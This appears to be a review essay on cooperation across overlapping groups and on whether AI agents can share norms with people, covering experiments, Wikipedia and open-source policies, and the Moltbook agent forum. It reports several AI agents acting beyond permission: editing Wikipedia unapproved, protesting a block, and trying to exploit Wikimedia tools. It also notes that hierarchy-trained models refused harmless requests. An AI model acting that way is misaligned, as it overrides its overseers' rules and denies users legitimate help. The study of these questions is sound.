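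Overlap may, however, help with the problem of who takes on the burden of punishing. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015) models agents who take part in several partly overlapping groups, where a free rider who has been punished may cooperate later to avoid further punishment. Belonging to several groups gives an agent willing to punish more occasions to do so, so evolution can act more strongly on that willingness. In the model, punishment and cooperation evolved easily, even in sizeable groups. But the model changed several assumptions of earlier ones at once, so we can't attribute the result to overlap alone.

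### Behaving differently in different groups

In set theory's basic model, a cooperator cooperates in all its sets, but a person may be generous with friends and ruthless at work. Fu, Tarnita and Christakis (2012) extended the theory so that agents could treat members of their own sets differently from outsiders. They derived conditions under which agents come to favour their own group, and explored cases in which agents might favour outsiders.

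In *Evolution of prosocial behavior in multilayer populations*, Su, McAvoy and colleagues (2020) gave agents a separate strategy for each domain of life. Agents copy their neighbours' behaviour within a domain, but whom they copy depends on the neighbours' total success in all domains. For instance, people may copy how a woman behaves in politics because she does well in business.

In the simplest example, ten people form a ring and deal with two neighbours each, both at work and as friends. At first, one person cooperates at work, and one of her friends cooperates with friends. If the two domains are separate, selection favours cooperation at work only if b/c, the benefit of help divided by what the helper gives up, exceeds 8/3, or about 2.67. If the domains are linked and b/c is 10 among friends, the threshold at work falls to 1.74. Her colleagues exploit her, but her friend's help makes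 her more successful overall, so her colleagues are more likely to copy what she does at work.

Su and colleagues also studied six real communities. Among 39 customers of a Zambian tailor shop, cooperation from one starting arrangement would spread through social ties alone only if their b/c was above 93.3. Adding professional ties with a b/c of 30 lowered this threshold to 53.6. That is a large drop, but friends can rarely do each other favours that help the recipient over fifty times as much as they burden the giver.

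Linking domains can also make cooperation harder, as some combinations of benefits did in one domain of a three-domain example. Su and colleagues also assume weak selection and fixed ties, so nobody can drop a friend who gives nothing back. The mechanism depends on people copying what a successful person does even when that isn't what made the person successful. In the ring, the woman who cooperates at work takes from her friend and gives him nothing in return, and part of her influence at work comes from what she takes.

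People may also carry a habit from one domain into another. According to the University of Pennsylvania's *Context-dependent behavior can make cooperation flourish*, this spillover tends to favour cooperation in every domain at once. With six people and a single domain, about half of all possible networks favour spite, in which people accept a loss to harm others. When the same interactions were divided among four domains, all the networks favoured cooperation. However, *Diverse strategic identities induce dynamical states in evolutionary games* (2020) let agents use a different strategy with each partner and found that the dominant strategy could change across the whole system. Flexible behaviour may therefore allow cooperation to arise but not ensure that it lasts.

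### Dividing time between groups

An agent that belongs to two groups usually has to divide its time or money between them. In 2010, Georgios Chalkiadakis, Edith Elkind and colleagues set out a theory of cooperative games with overlapping coalitions. In these games, each agent splits its resources among several coalitions, each coalition earns an amount that depends on what its members put in, and the members divide the earnings.

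As in a hedonic game, an arrangement is stable if no set of agents can do better by deviating. But an agent that deviates in one coalition may still belong to others, so its gain depends on how all its partners respond. Suppose Alice splits all ten of her weekly working hours equally between a project with Bob and one with Carol, and earns 6 from each, for a total of 12. Dan then offers her 8 for five hours, or 3 for one hour. If Alice takes one hour away from Bob's project, the project's total earnings fall from 12 to 10. The table shows what she would earn in total.

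| How Bob and Carol respond | Alice moves five hours from Bob to Dan | Alice moves one hour from Bob to Dan |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop paying her | 8 | 3 |
| Only Bob stops paying her | 14 | 9 |
| Bob pays her what is left after taking his usual 6 | 14 | 13 |

Only the first response keeps Alice from leaving. The more widely an agent's partners react to a breach, the more the agent risks losing, up to everything it has in all its groups, so more arrangements are stable. Chalkiadakis, Elkind and colleagues define a separate version of the core for each kind of response. A set of agents that would block an arrangement under a mild response may not block it under a harsh one.

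The theory assumes these responses, but Carol has no obvious reason to punish Alice for what she did to Bob. She would have to find out about it, and if she ended the project, she would lose her own 6. This is again the problem of who bears the burden of punishing, now spread across several groups. Bob and Carol could solve it if they belonged to a group of their own that expected members to stand by each other.

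Two agents who meet in two groups can sustain cooperation in both without a third party. Suppose they play the donation game in each group, with a 50% chance of another round after each one. In the first group, help costs 1 and is worth 3, so the threat of losing future help is enough to sustain cooperation. In the second, help costs 1 and is worth only 1.5, so the same threat would work only if the chance of another round were at least 67%. Now suppose that a refusal in either group ends cooperation in both. An agent that always helps gets 2.5 per round over an expected two rounds, or 5 in total. One that refuses in both groups at once gets 3 + 1.5 = 4.5 and then nothing. Helping is the better choice because the first group's incentive to cooperate is strong enough to make up for the shortfall in the second.

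The economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston analysed this effect in 1990 for firms that compete in several markets, where it can help them keep prices high. Linking the groups can also reduce cooperation. With a 40% chance of another round, the first group could sustain cooperation alone, but the linked threat is too weak to sustain it in both. An accidental refusal also ends cooperation in two groups instead of one. Keeping the groups separate limits this damage, as mild first penalties do within a group.

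### When groups demand different things

An agent can divide its time among several groups, but it can't obey two norms that require opposite acts. People face such conflicts when, for example, an employer wants a secret kept and a professional body wants it reported. AI agents face them routinely, because an agent may have to follow the norms of its developer, its user and the platform it acts on. The agent that sent Matplotlib a speed improvement may have been doing what its owner wanted when it broke the project's rule about issues for newcomers.

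Suppose a woman has an AI agent that reads an online support group for her. The group forbids members to pass on what others write about their health. She asks the agent what her neighbour has posted there about his illness. The agent's developer requires it to do what users ask unless that would cause serious harm, and has given it no specific rules for support groups.

One solution is a fixed ranking of duties. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then instructions from businesses that build products with its models, then instructions from users. A ranking is predictable and makes an agent harder to hijack. In 2024, Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to ignore lower-ranked instructions that conflicted with higher-ranked ones. The model resisted attacks better, including kinds it had not been trained on,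 but it also refused some harmless requests.

The support group has no place in this ranking. By default, the Model Spec gives instructions in web pages and other outside text no authority of their own. This protects users from hostile text, but it also means a community's rules bind the agent only if someone higher in the ranking wants it to follow them. An agent that applied the ranking mechanically would tell the woman about her neighbour's illness. A ranking also doesn't account for how much is at stake for each party, so a user's passing curiosity can outweigh a rule that matters a great deal to the group.

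Another solution is to let the rule depend on the context, as in contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy. On this account, whether it is right to pass on information depends on what it is, whom it concerns, who sends it to whom, and on what terms. A doctor may describe a patient's illness to a specialist but not to the patient's employer. Similarly, the agent could tell the woman about a treatment that members recommend, but not what illness her neighbour has. Many apparent conflicts then disappear, because each norm covers only its own kind of situation.

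Recognising the situation is difficult. The woman might say she is the neighbour's nurse, and the agent may be unable to check. Some situations belong to two contexts at once, such as a conversation with a colleague who is also a friend. The agent also has to know the local norm, and Wynn and colleagues' experiments with newcomers showed that this is hard to learn by watching.

Joel Leibo and colleagues (2025) argue that communities should set many of these norms themselves. They compare society to a patchwork quilt that people keep sewing without a final design. They reject what they call the axiom of rational convergence, the assumption that reasonable people would agree on a single ethics if they could talk for long enough under ideal conditions. If people won't converge, giving all AI systems a single set of values imposes some communities' views on the rest, which may provoke resistance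 and make people trust the systems less. To manage conflict without first settling who is right, they propose that AI systems fit their conduct to the context, that communities be able to customise that conduct, that norms keep adapting, and that authority be divided among many overlapping centres.

In the example, the support group would decide what the agent may pass on, and a group with different needs could set a different rule. This gives the people most affected by a rule a say in it, which a developer's ranking or list of contexts does not. It also limits the damage from a bad rule, because other communities don't have to adopt it.

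But Boyd and Richerson's result implies that a local norm can be cruel as well as wise, and a community could customise its agents to help it mistreat a minority. Someone outside the community then has to set limits, and people who disagree about ethics will disagree about those limits too. Leibo and colleagues' argument also depends on how lasting moral disagreement is. If it mostly comes from ignorance or conflicting interests, a common standard might be worth the resistance it meets at first.

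Local norms also don't settle which community's rules apply when an agent belongs to two at once. The woman's family may expect its members, and an agent that works for them, to share news of a neighbour's illness so that the family can help him. The family's norm and the support group's norm are both reasonable, and both apply to the request. One answer is nested institutions, in which a wider body settles disputes between smaller ones, but both groups must accept that body.

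The three approaches can be combined. A developer could rank a short list of serious limits above everything else, so that the agent would warn the woman if her neighbour had posted a plan to attack her. Where none of those limits applied, the agent could follow the norms of the place where it got the information. If two groups' norms still conflicted, it could tell the people concerned and decline to act for one group against the other, as a lawyer does when two clients' interests clash. Some requests would go unmet, but each group could still rely on the agent's commitments to it.

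## Can humans and AI agents belong to the same group?

Members of a group share norms and recognise one another as members. A mixed group, made up of humans and AI agents, might lack either shared norms or mutual recognition. Experiments can test whether people and agents come to share conventions and cooperate. Communities decide whether to recognise an agent as a member, and some, such as Wikipedia, have already had to make that decision.

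### Describing a shape together

Groups of people and groups of LLM agents can each settle on a convention without a leader. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the two mix. Each session had 24 players and lasted 40 rounds. In each round, a program paired the players at random and showed them all the same tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces. Each player described it in one English sentence, then saw their partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were in meaning. Higher scores earned the human players more money.

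The people came from Chinese universities. They knew any partner might be an AI agent, but not how many agents there were, if any. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can interpret images. The table shows the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where 1 means identical.

| Share of AI agents | People | Agents | Similarity at the end | Change from the all-human group |
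|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.70 | – |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8.0% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23.1% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −14.5% |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.73 | +4.3% |

When agents made up the smallest share of the group, they seemed to move toward people's way of describing the figure more than people moved toward theirs, though three agents are too few to be sure. At every higher share, people moved more than the agents did. Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people agree, a moderate number pull the group in two directions, and a large majority lead it to adopt the agents' descriptions.

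The descriptions also became more geometric with more agents. The lasting vocabulary included "rabbit" and "sit" with three agents, and "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical" with eighteen. A language model rated, from 0 to 1, how much each description compared the figure to something real, and the average rating fell from 0.80 to 0.05. Chen and colleagues expect new members to find such geometric descriptions harder to adopt, but no newcomers joined their groups.

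The similarity score recovered at 75% agents partly because agents described the figure in similar ways from the start, and 153 of the 276 possible pairs in that group consisted of two agents. Only 15 pairs consisted of two people, so the score is weak evidence of whether the six people agreed with one another. How far their own descriptions moved is better evidence that they joined the agents.

### Why a few agents can steer a group

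Chen and colleagues give two reasons for the agents' influence. The agents all ran on one model and started with similar descriptions, so a person who met several of them kept seeing the same idea. The agents also moved toward their partners' descriptions considerably less than people did in the first twenty rounds.

To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the experiment with three more groups, each made up of sixteen people and eight agents. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners and those in another to stick to their own descriptions. The agents in the third group ran on a smaller model.

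| Agents | Similarity at the end | Influence on ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate | No significant change | 0.34 |
| Told to stick to their own descriptions | 0.48 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.73 | 0.46 |

The last column compares the agents' influence on the ideas in the final descriptions, such as a rabbit or a set of triangles, with their influence on the words. Stubborn agents had more influence on the ideas and made agreement harder, as the explanation predicts. The smaller model could not keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, which may be why people in that group found it easier to agree.

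The results for the imitating agents fit the explanation less well. If agreement broke down because agents adapted too little, the imitating agents should have restored it, since they adapted readily, but they made no clear difference.

Some of these results could be due to chance. Judging by the numbers of participants, each condition was a single group of 24, so the experiment can't show how much two groups with the same mix would have differed. Every group also described the same figure, and all the agents came from one family of models. A moderate share of agents may well make agreement harder, but the shares at which agreement falls and recovers could be quite different for other models and tasks.

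After the game, the researchers showed people nine of the rounds they had played. People guessed whether each partner had been an AI agent and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. They were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI agent, even after the researchers allowed for how close the description was to their own and to the group's. A dull description, such as a list of triangles, might have made people both suspect an AI agent and dislike the description, so the gap may not reflect prejudice against AI.

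When agents made up 75% of the group, the reluctance reversed, though this result comes from six people. These people also agreed less with their group's final description than people in the group with three agents did. Chen and colleagues suggest they conformed to the majority more than they were persuaded by it.

### Cooperating with a known machine

Both players gain from matching when they describe a figure, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow a norm with a machine when doing so goes against their own interest. Many experiments have found a "machine penalty", in which people cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine than with a human. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people are also more willing to exploit machines and feel less guilty about it. It describes a 2019 experiment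 by Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues in which bots were better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when their partners learned they were bots.

People's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people depends partly on how the machine behaves. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people exchanged messages with a new partner in each of ten rounds and knew whether it was a human or a machine. They cooperated with fair agents about as often as with other people, but less with selfish agents and with agents that nearly always cooperated. People may see little risk in failing to cooperate with a partner that cooperates whatever they do.

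Conversation can also raise cooperation. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which has the same conflict as the donation game. Each player got 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 37. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. In this game, a chance of at least 35% is enough for the threat of losing a partner's future cooperation to make cooperating worthwhile, so two players who trusted each other had good reason to cooperate throughout.

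People cooperated with their AI partner, GPT-5.2, in 49% of rounds when they could not talk to it and in 84% when they could chat with it once before each game. Chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. The AI nearly always began by cooperating, and when cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

People who could chat before every round cooperated with the AI about 8 percentage points more often than other participants did with a human partner. Their strategies also seemed to differ. The most common strategy with a human was tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. An estimated 40% of people used it with a human and none with the AI. With the AI, 40% cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% with a human.

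Unconditional cooperation could mean that people trusted the AI, or that they did not treat it as a partner to hold to account. The experiment can't show which, because the AI defected so rarely that few people had anything to retaliate against. Across the experiment, people who had threatened to punish a defection did so only about half the time. The comparisons could also reflect differences between laboratories, because the sessions with an AI partner and chat took place in Lancaster, while those without chat and those between two people took place in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos expect this to matter little, since both laboratories recruit similar students.

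How people treat a machine can also depend on who they believe benefits from its work. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) compared how 1,198 people treated machine partners. People reciprocated much more when they knew a human would receive the machine's earnings than when they knew nobody would. Some apparent goodwill toward an AI agent may therefore be goodwill toward the person it works for.

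### One machine among several people

These effects may be weaker in a group, because its members respond to everyone at once. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, had 236 people play a public goods game in groups of three humans and one simple bot. They told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. In each of ten rounds, each player had 100 tokens to keep or contribute, and the organiser multiplied contributions by 1.5 before sharing them equally. Players saw only the group's total.

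The bot's label made almost no difference. Contributions began at about 40–50 tokens and fell to 30–40 under every label, and the researchers' analysis ruled out an average effect of more than five tokens. The label also barely changed people's beliefs about what others gave and what others thought they should give, which are the two expectations in Bicchieri's account of a norm.

However, whether the bot contributed everything or nothing also made no significant difference to how much people gave. If people could not tell that one player was giving nothing, it isn't surprising that they ignored its label. The result applies to groups where members can't see who did what, and people might react differently to an AI agent they could identify as the free rider. In the survey afterwards, people who believed they had played with an AI described it as trustworthy and part of the team, but more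 as a tool than a teammate.

Having other people in the group may also protect cooperation. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, in which participants believed that all their partners were machines and cooperated less. Punishment raised cooperation, but only a combination of rewards and punishments closed the gap.

### Agents that drift from their assigned identity

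The values in an agent's instructions may not last once it starts talking to others. Zhang, Huang and Wang (2025), in *Evolving Collective Cognition in Human–Agent Hybrid Societies*, placed a human researcher among LLM agents to study this. In one simulation, thirty agents debated a plan to build a waste incinerator in their neighbourhood. Their instructions made ten of them environmentalists, ten supporters of economic growth and ten neutral. The researcher posed as a new resident and argued for one side, either calmly or emotionally.

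Calm arguments for the environment won over nine of the ten neutral agents and weakened the views of some growth supporters, while calm arguments for growth had little effect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that agents have stances of their own, learned in training, that can override the identities given in their instructions.

In *Beyond Preset Identities*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the incinerator debate ten times for each condition and drew more cautious conclusions. Neutral agents ended up leaning toward the environmental side in every condition, even when they neither talked to one another nor heard from the researcher. This suggests that the lean came more from the model, GPT-4o, than from interaction in the group. The changes were also modest. The most effective arguments moved agents an average of 1.3 points on a seven-point scale.

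Some agents moderated their views without changing sides. After emotional arguments for growth, eight environmentalist agents moved from 7 to 6. They acknowledged the need for jobs but still put the environment first and rated the speaker as untrustworthy. Among other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash agents moved by 0.2 points or less on average, and Llama 3.1 8B agents by about 2. How firmly an agent keeps its assigned identity therefore depends heavily on its model.

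The other simulation placed ten agents in a café, with roles such as owner, staff, regular customer and tourist. The researcher joined them as a temporary worker. The 2025 paper reports that the owner lost influence and that agents formed alliances based on shared opinions instead of rank. According to the later paper, a staff member and a tourist who had exchanged no messages in the first 50 steps became the most talkative pair in the last 25. They kept proposing ways to coordinate and disagreeing about them.

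This is weak evidence that group boundaries dissolved. In the first 25 steps, 86% of messages already passed between agents with different roles, so roles had never divided the agents much. The later paper analyses a single run, in which the researchers also staged a confrontation. Both simulations had one researcher among ten or thirty agents, so they are better evidence of how agents respond to a person than of how people and agents form a group.

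### What Wikipedia and open-source projects decided

Outside the laboratory, communities have had to write rules for AI contributors. In March 2026, Wikipedia barred text written by large language models from its articles, according to InternetUA's *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. Wikipedia's stated reason is that such text often breaks its core policies. Editors may still use a model to help with translation, and to polish their own writing as long as they don't insert passages it has generated.

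Wikipedia later blocked an AI agent called TomWikiAssist for editing without permission. The agent then published posts complaining of discrimination against AI, much as the agent rejected by Matplotlib had done. Wikipedia has long let automated programs edit, including ClueBot NG, which removes vandalism. But its bot policy requires them to have approval and a human operator responsible for what they do.

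Wikipedians have given different reasons for keeping AI out. The site's co-founder Jimmy Wales said in June 2026 that newer models invent fewer facts but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He thought AI agents could usefully alert editors to obscure news. IBTimes UK's *English Wikipedia Prohibits Editors From Using AI* (2026), based on an interview with the volunteer Ellia Lebleu, describes the ban as protecting a "purely human-written corpus". If reliability were the only objection, a sufficiently accurate agent could one day become an editor, but this second reason would exclude AI agents however accurate they became.

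In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions on its platforms, including editing its wikis (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*). The foundation believed that OpenAI operated the agents. None of the edits were on pages that general readers see, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). The agents also tried to exploit a note-taking tool but failed, and the foundation found no evidence that they had compromised its systems.

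Open-source projects range from refusing AI-written code to accepting it if a person vouches for it. In June 2025, the QEMU project, which develops a program that lets one kind of computer imitate another, began to decline contributions "believed to include or derive from AI generated content". It did so because contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do this while the copyright status of AI output was unclear.

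The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, requires a similar certificate but permits AI tools. Its guidance forbids AI agents from signing the certificate, because "only humans can legally certify" it. The person who submits the code has to review it, sign the certificate and take full responsibility for the code.

The LLVM project, which develops a toolkit for building compilers, adopted a policy in early 2026 requiring "a human in the loop". Contributors may use any tool they like, but they must read what it produces before asking anyone else to review it. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. The project's main concern was its reviewers' time, since a contributor can generate code in minutes that takes an expert hours to check.

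In the .NET project, a maintainer must ask for each of the agent's pull requests, which is close to the Linux kernel's arrangement. None of these communities treats an agent as a member in its own right, although they are only a handful among many thousands of projects. Better agents would weaken some of their reasons, such as concerns about invented facts and poor code, but would do less to remove the need for someone who can sign for a contribution and take responsibility for it later.

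### Must a member be able to bind itself?

When a contributor signs off on a change to Linux, others can hold that person accountable for it. Whether every full member of a group must be able to be accountable in this way, or only needs to take part reliably, depends on what holds a group together.

The case for requiring it can start from Margaret Gilbert's account of joint commitment, which she developed for people. In her account, the parties are bound once each has openly shown they are ready to commit and all of them know this. No one can then cancel the commitment alone. Each owes it to the others to play their part, and may rebuke anyone who doesn't.

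If groups rest on such commitments, an AI agent can be a member only if it can be bound by them. An agent can write "I agree", but its owner can usually change its instructions, erase its memory or shut it down without asking the group. Someone outside the commitment could therefore cancel the agent's part in it, which suggests that the agent never had the power to commit itself.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that we can hold someone to account, for example by rebuking them, only if they can recognise a demand as justified and act on it for that reason. A block, by contrast, stops an agent from editing whether or not it understands why. TomWikiAssist's complaints looked like a member's demand for fair treatment, but a model trained on human complaints can produce similar ones without any grasp of fairness. The complaints are therefore poor evidence that it could hold others to account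 or be held to account itself.

Defenders of a functional view reply that membership depends on what an agent does and how it responds to others. They can draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argues that people act together when each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and each adjusts to what the others do. Obligations usually arise as well, but on his account two people could paint a house together without them. An AI agent that plans and adjusts with its colleagues might meet Bratman's conditions, if its plans count as intentions.

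Another argument for the functional view comes from companies. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. A company doesn't need to feel guilt to meet these conditions. If an organisation can qualify because of how it works, software might too. Critics can reply that companies consist of people who do feel guilt, and who can change a company's conduct when others blame it.

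People seem able to treat machines as subject to sanctions without believing that machines have feelings. In *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, participants did not think that bots wanted to avoid bans from communities such as Wikipedia, but thought that bots behaved as if they did. On the functional view, behaving this way may be enough for sanctions to guide an agent. But Yasseri and colleagues distinguish responding to a partner's actions from feeling obliged to reciprocate. People can feel they owe little to a machine even when it cooperates reliably, and on Gilbert's account such obligations bind members to one another.

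Reliability alone is too weak a test of membership. Wikipedia's ClueBot NG has removed vandalism dependably for years, but it can't discuss a new policy or admit that it misread an old one. A more demanding functional test would require an agent to notice when rules are broken, explain its conduct, accept correction and adapt when the rules change. LLM agents can do some of this, and a group could check how consistently they do it.

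Gilbert's account may also be too strict about who counts as a member. Families count infants as members, though nobody can hold an infant to a promise. A defender could say that infants belong as dependants, who are owed care but owe nothing. An agent could belong in that way only if it had interests of its own that others could look after. Groups can also grant some membership rights without granting others. An open-source project might let an agent comment and propose changes, but reserve votes and signatures for people who can be held responsible for them.

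The two views differ most clearly over an agent that behaves well but whose owner stays in control. Suppose an agent has kept a support group's confidences for two years, and its owner then orders it to reveal one. If it obeys, a functionalist might say that the group has lost a good member to outside pressure, as it might lose a human member whose boss threatened to sack him. But the human could have refused, and the others could blame him for giving in. If the agent could not have refused, the group had been relying on the owner not to give such an order.

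The owner could promise the group not to interfere, but the group would then be holding the owner to account rather than the agent. The agent itself would be bound only if it could keep its word even when its owner ordered otherwise. An agent that follows the ranking in OpenAI's Model Spec could not promise this, because it puts its owner's instructions above the group's rules.

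## What groups do AI agents form when left to themselves?

In most experiments on shared norms, researchers choose the game, the partners and the payoffs. Since early 2026, they have also been able to watch large numbers of agents that decide for themselves what to do and whom to talk to. These agents often behave alike, but that doesn't show that they share a norm. Suppose a hundred agents on a forum all open their posts with a compliment. They may have picked up the habit from one another and come to expect it. Or their models may have learned during training to flatter people, they may have the same instructions, or flattery may get them more votes.

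These explanations lead to different predictions. A habit that comes from training should appear even in agents that have never met, and may be missing in agents that run on another model. A habit that comes from instructions should change when someone rewrites those instructions. If agents keep up a habit to get votes, it should fade when votes no longer matter. If the habit is a norm, agents should follow it because they expect others to, and should object when someone doesn't.

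### How Moltbook works

Moltbook, a forum laid out like Reddit, opened in late January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in communities called submolts, while people are only supposed to watch. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They debated whether they were conscious, announced a religion called Crustafarianism and wrote manifestos against humanity, all of which made international news.

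*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how agents join Moltbook. An owner runs OpenClaw, free software that keeps an AI agent working continuously, and installs a set of instructions from Moltbook. The agent then regularly downloads and follows a checklist from Moltbook's server, which tells it to read the feed and perhaps comment or write a post. Agents did this every few hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February.

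### Studies that disagree

The best evidence for norms on Moltbook comes from Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*. They took 189 submolts with at least 100 posts each and used software to cluster posts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to classify whether the ten most typical posts in each cluster followed a clear norm. The model classified 406 of the 861 clusters as following one, and 130 submolts had at least one such cluster.

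Feng and colleagues also found signs of enforcement. In February, a token-trading scheme called mbc-20 flooded the site with snippets of code. The scheme accounted for nearly 600,000 posts, 57% of the total, and for 96% of the posts on 9 February. In submolts on other subjects, they found 886 posts about the flood and classed 305 of them as complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Some came from submolts that the flood had not reached.

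Similar posts are weak evidence of a norm. The token posts resemble one another because the scheme requires a fixed format, and other posts may be similar because of the agents' training or instructions. The complaints are better evidence, since they show agents objecting to what others did. But agents made only about one complaint for every 2,000 token posts, and a complaint alone did the offender no harm.

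Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether taking part in a society of AI agents changes an agent. For each set of ten posts by an agent, they checked whether its next ten were closer in meaning to the most popular posts in the set than to the least popular. The next ten were no closer to the popular posts than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. They also compared the 20 posts an agent wrote before commenting on someone else's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts moved no closer to the post it had commented on than to a random post from the same day.

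The same researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend notable users or posts. Only 15 received comments, and only one received recommendations of real users or posts. Even those recommendations differed from one another.

Zerhoudi and colleagues likewise saw little sign of a community. In 91% of discussions, the author of the original post never came back to comment, and in 86% no comment received a reply. Agents could downvote bad posts but rarely did, casting about 19,000 downvotes on posts compared with more than 3 million upvotes. The researchers found no evidence that agents enforced norms.

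Three of the studies measured reciprocity, the share of links between agents that run both ways. A link runs both ways if, for example, two agents comment on each other's posts.

| Study | Period in 2026 | Agents | What it mainly measured | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Launch to 8 February | 38,830 authors of posts | How individual agents changed | Not reported |
| Ning Li | Launch to 10 February | 55,932 | Timing of posts | 1.1% |
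| Feng and colleagues | 27 January to 28 February | 148,335 | Similar posts and complaints | 2.9% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January to 9 March | 120,811 authors of posts | Replies, votes and changes of instructions | 3.3% |

The studies cite figures of 20–60% for human platforms. These don't all measure the same thing, since Twitter's figure counts who follows whom, but the gap is too wide for differences in measurement to explain.

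### How far the findings fit together

Some of the disagreement is only apparent. Feng and colleagues looked at how similar the posts in a community were, while Li and colleagues looked at how each agent changed. If agents arrive with the same habits, a submolt can fill up with similar posts without the agents influencing each other. The samples also differed, since Li and colleagues' data end the day before the flood of 9 February and exclude identical posts that appeared more than 1,000 times.

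The findings on votes conflict. Feng and colleagues report that 71% of 9,214 agents strayed further from their profile descriptions after their most popular post, and they conclude that popularity caused the drift. But they also found that agents drifted over their first week anyway, so posts written after any given date would tend to match the profile less. An agent that joined the token scheme after its most popular post would also seem to have drifted.

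Li and colleagues' comparison with shuffled votes avoids this problem, so their result is the better evidence on feedback. But their test could include only agents that had written at least 20 posts in the forum's first twelve days. It also measured the meaning and wording of posts, so it could miss an agent that learned to follow a rule, such as not posting adverts, while writing about the same subjects. Twelve days is also short compared with the year over which connected agents on Chirper.ai grew more alike.

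*The Moltbook Files* (2026) describes the drift as agents returning from their assigned roles to the broader behaviour they learned in training. That would make agents more alike even if they didn't influence each other. But Feng and colleagues measured only how far agents moved from their profiles, not what they moved toward.

### What changed when the instructions changed

Some of the agents' apparent social character came from the checklist. Until about 1 March, it had no step for checking replies to their own posts, so the low reciprocity is poor evidence about whether agents can keep up a relationship. Moltbook's instructions also included a suggestion to "share something you helped your human with today". Ning Li found that 17% of posts made before the site's 44-hour shutdown at the start of February used phrases such as "my human".

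Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of the instructions to study six changes to them. Posts per day fell by 48% after agents received a new checklist that included an instruction not to post just because it had been a while. When upvoting went from a recommendation to a step in the checklist, the share of comments with upvotes rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%. The researchers conclude that agents follow limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice.

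These are before-and-after comparisons, and other things changed at the same time. From 8 February, Moltbook limited what new agents could do on their first day, and the average number of actions fell by 88%. But the surge in token posts came a day later, and accounts created to post tokens may have commented little even without the limits. After a ban on promoting cryptocurrency in the main submolt, such posts fell by 83%, but their share of the submolt's posts fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, so most of the drop reflected a general decline in posting.

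Some habits persisted through all six changes, including the agents' flattering tone and the similar ways they described themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute these habits to the models. That is plausible, but they could also come from instructions that never changed or from what owners wrote when setting up their agents.

### Who was really posting?

It is also unclear how many of Moltbook's posts were the agents' own. A security flaw let people post as any agent, and owners can tell their agents what to write. An apparent norm among agents may therefore be their owners' norm.

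Ning Li tried to use timing to distinguish autonomous accounts from human-influenced ones. Agents should post at regular intervals when they follow a schedule and less regularly when people prompt them. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The result is 0 for an account that posts exactly every four hours, and it rises as the timing becomes more uneven. Of 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced.

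Li also traced six themes that made headlines, including Crustafarianism and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous account. Four other accounts wrote about a third of all comments. They posted almost all of these on a single day, often within seconds of one another, which suggests that one person ran them with a script.

But uneven timing doesn't prove that a person was involved. Moltbook changed its check-in schedule on 5 February, partway through the period Li's data covers. An agent that posted at every check-in might have had ten gaps of four hours and then forty of half an hour. It would score about 1.2 and count as human-influenced, even though it had followed the checklist exactly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found uneven timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents and took it as a sign of automation, because many of these agents acted less than a minute apart.

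Li's main check on the method used the 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent had to log in again. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 88% of the agents posting had uneven timing, which Li attributes to people bringing their agents back first. But over the first four days, the share with regular timing was far higher than before the shutdown. Li attributes this to scheduled agents returning before people did, which contradicts the first explanation.

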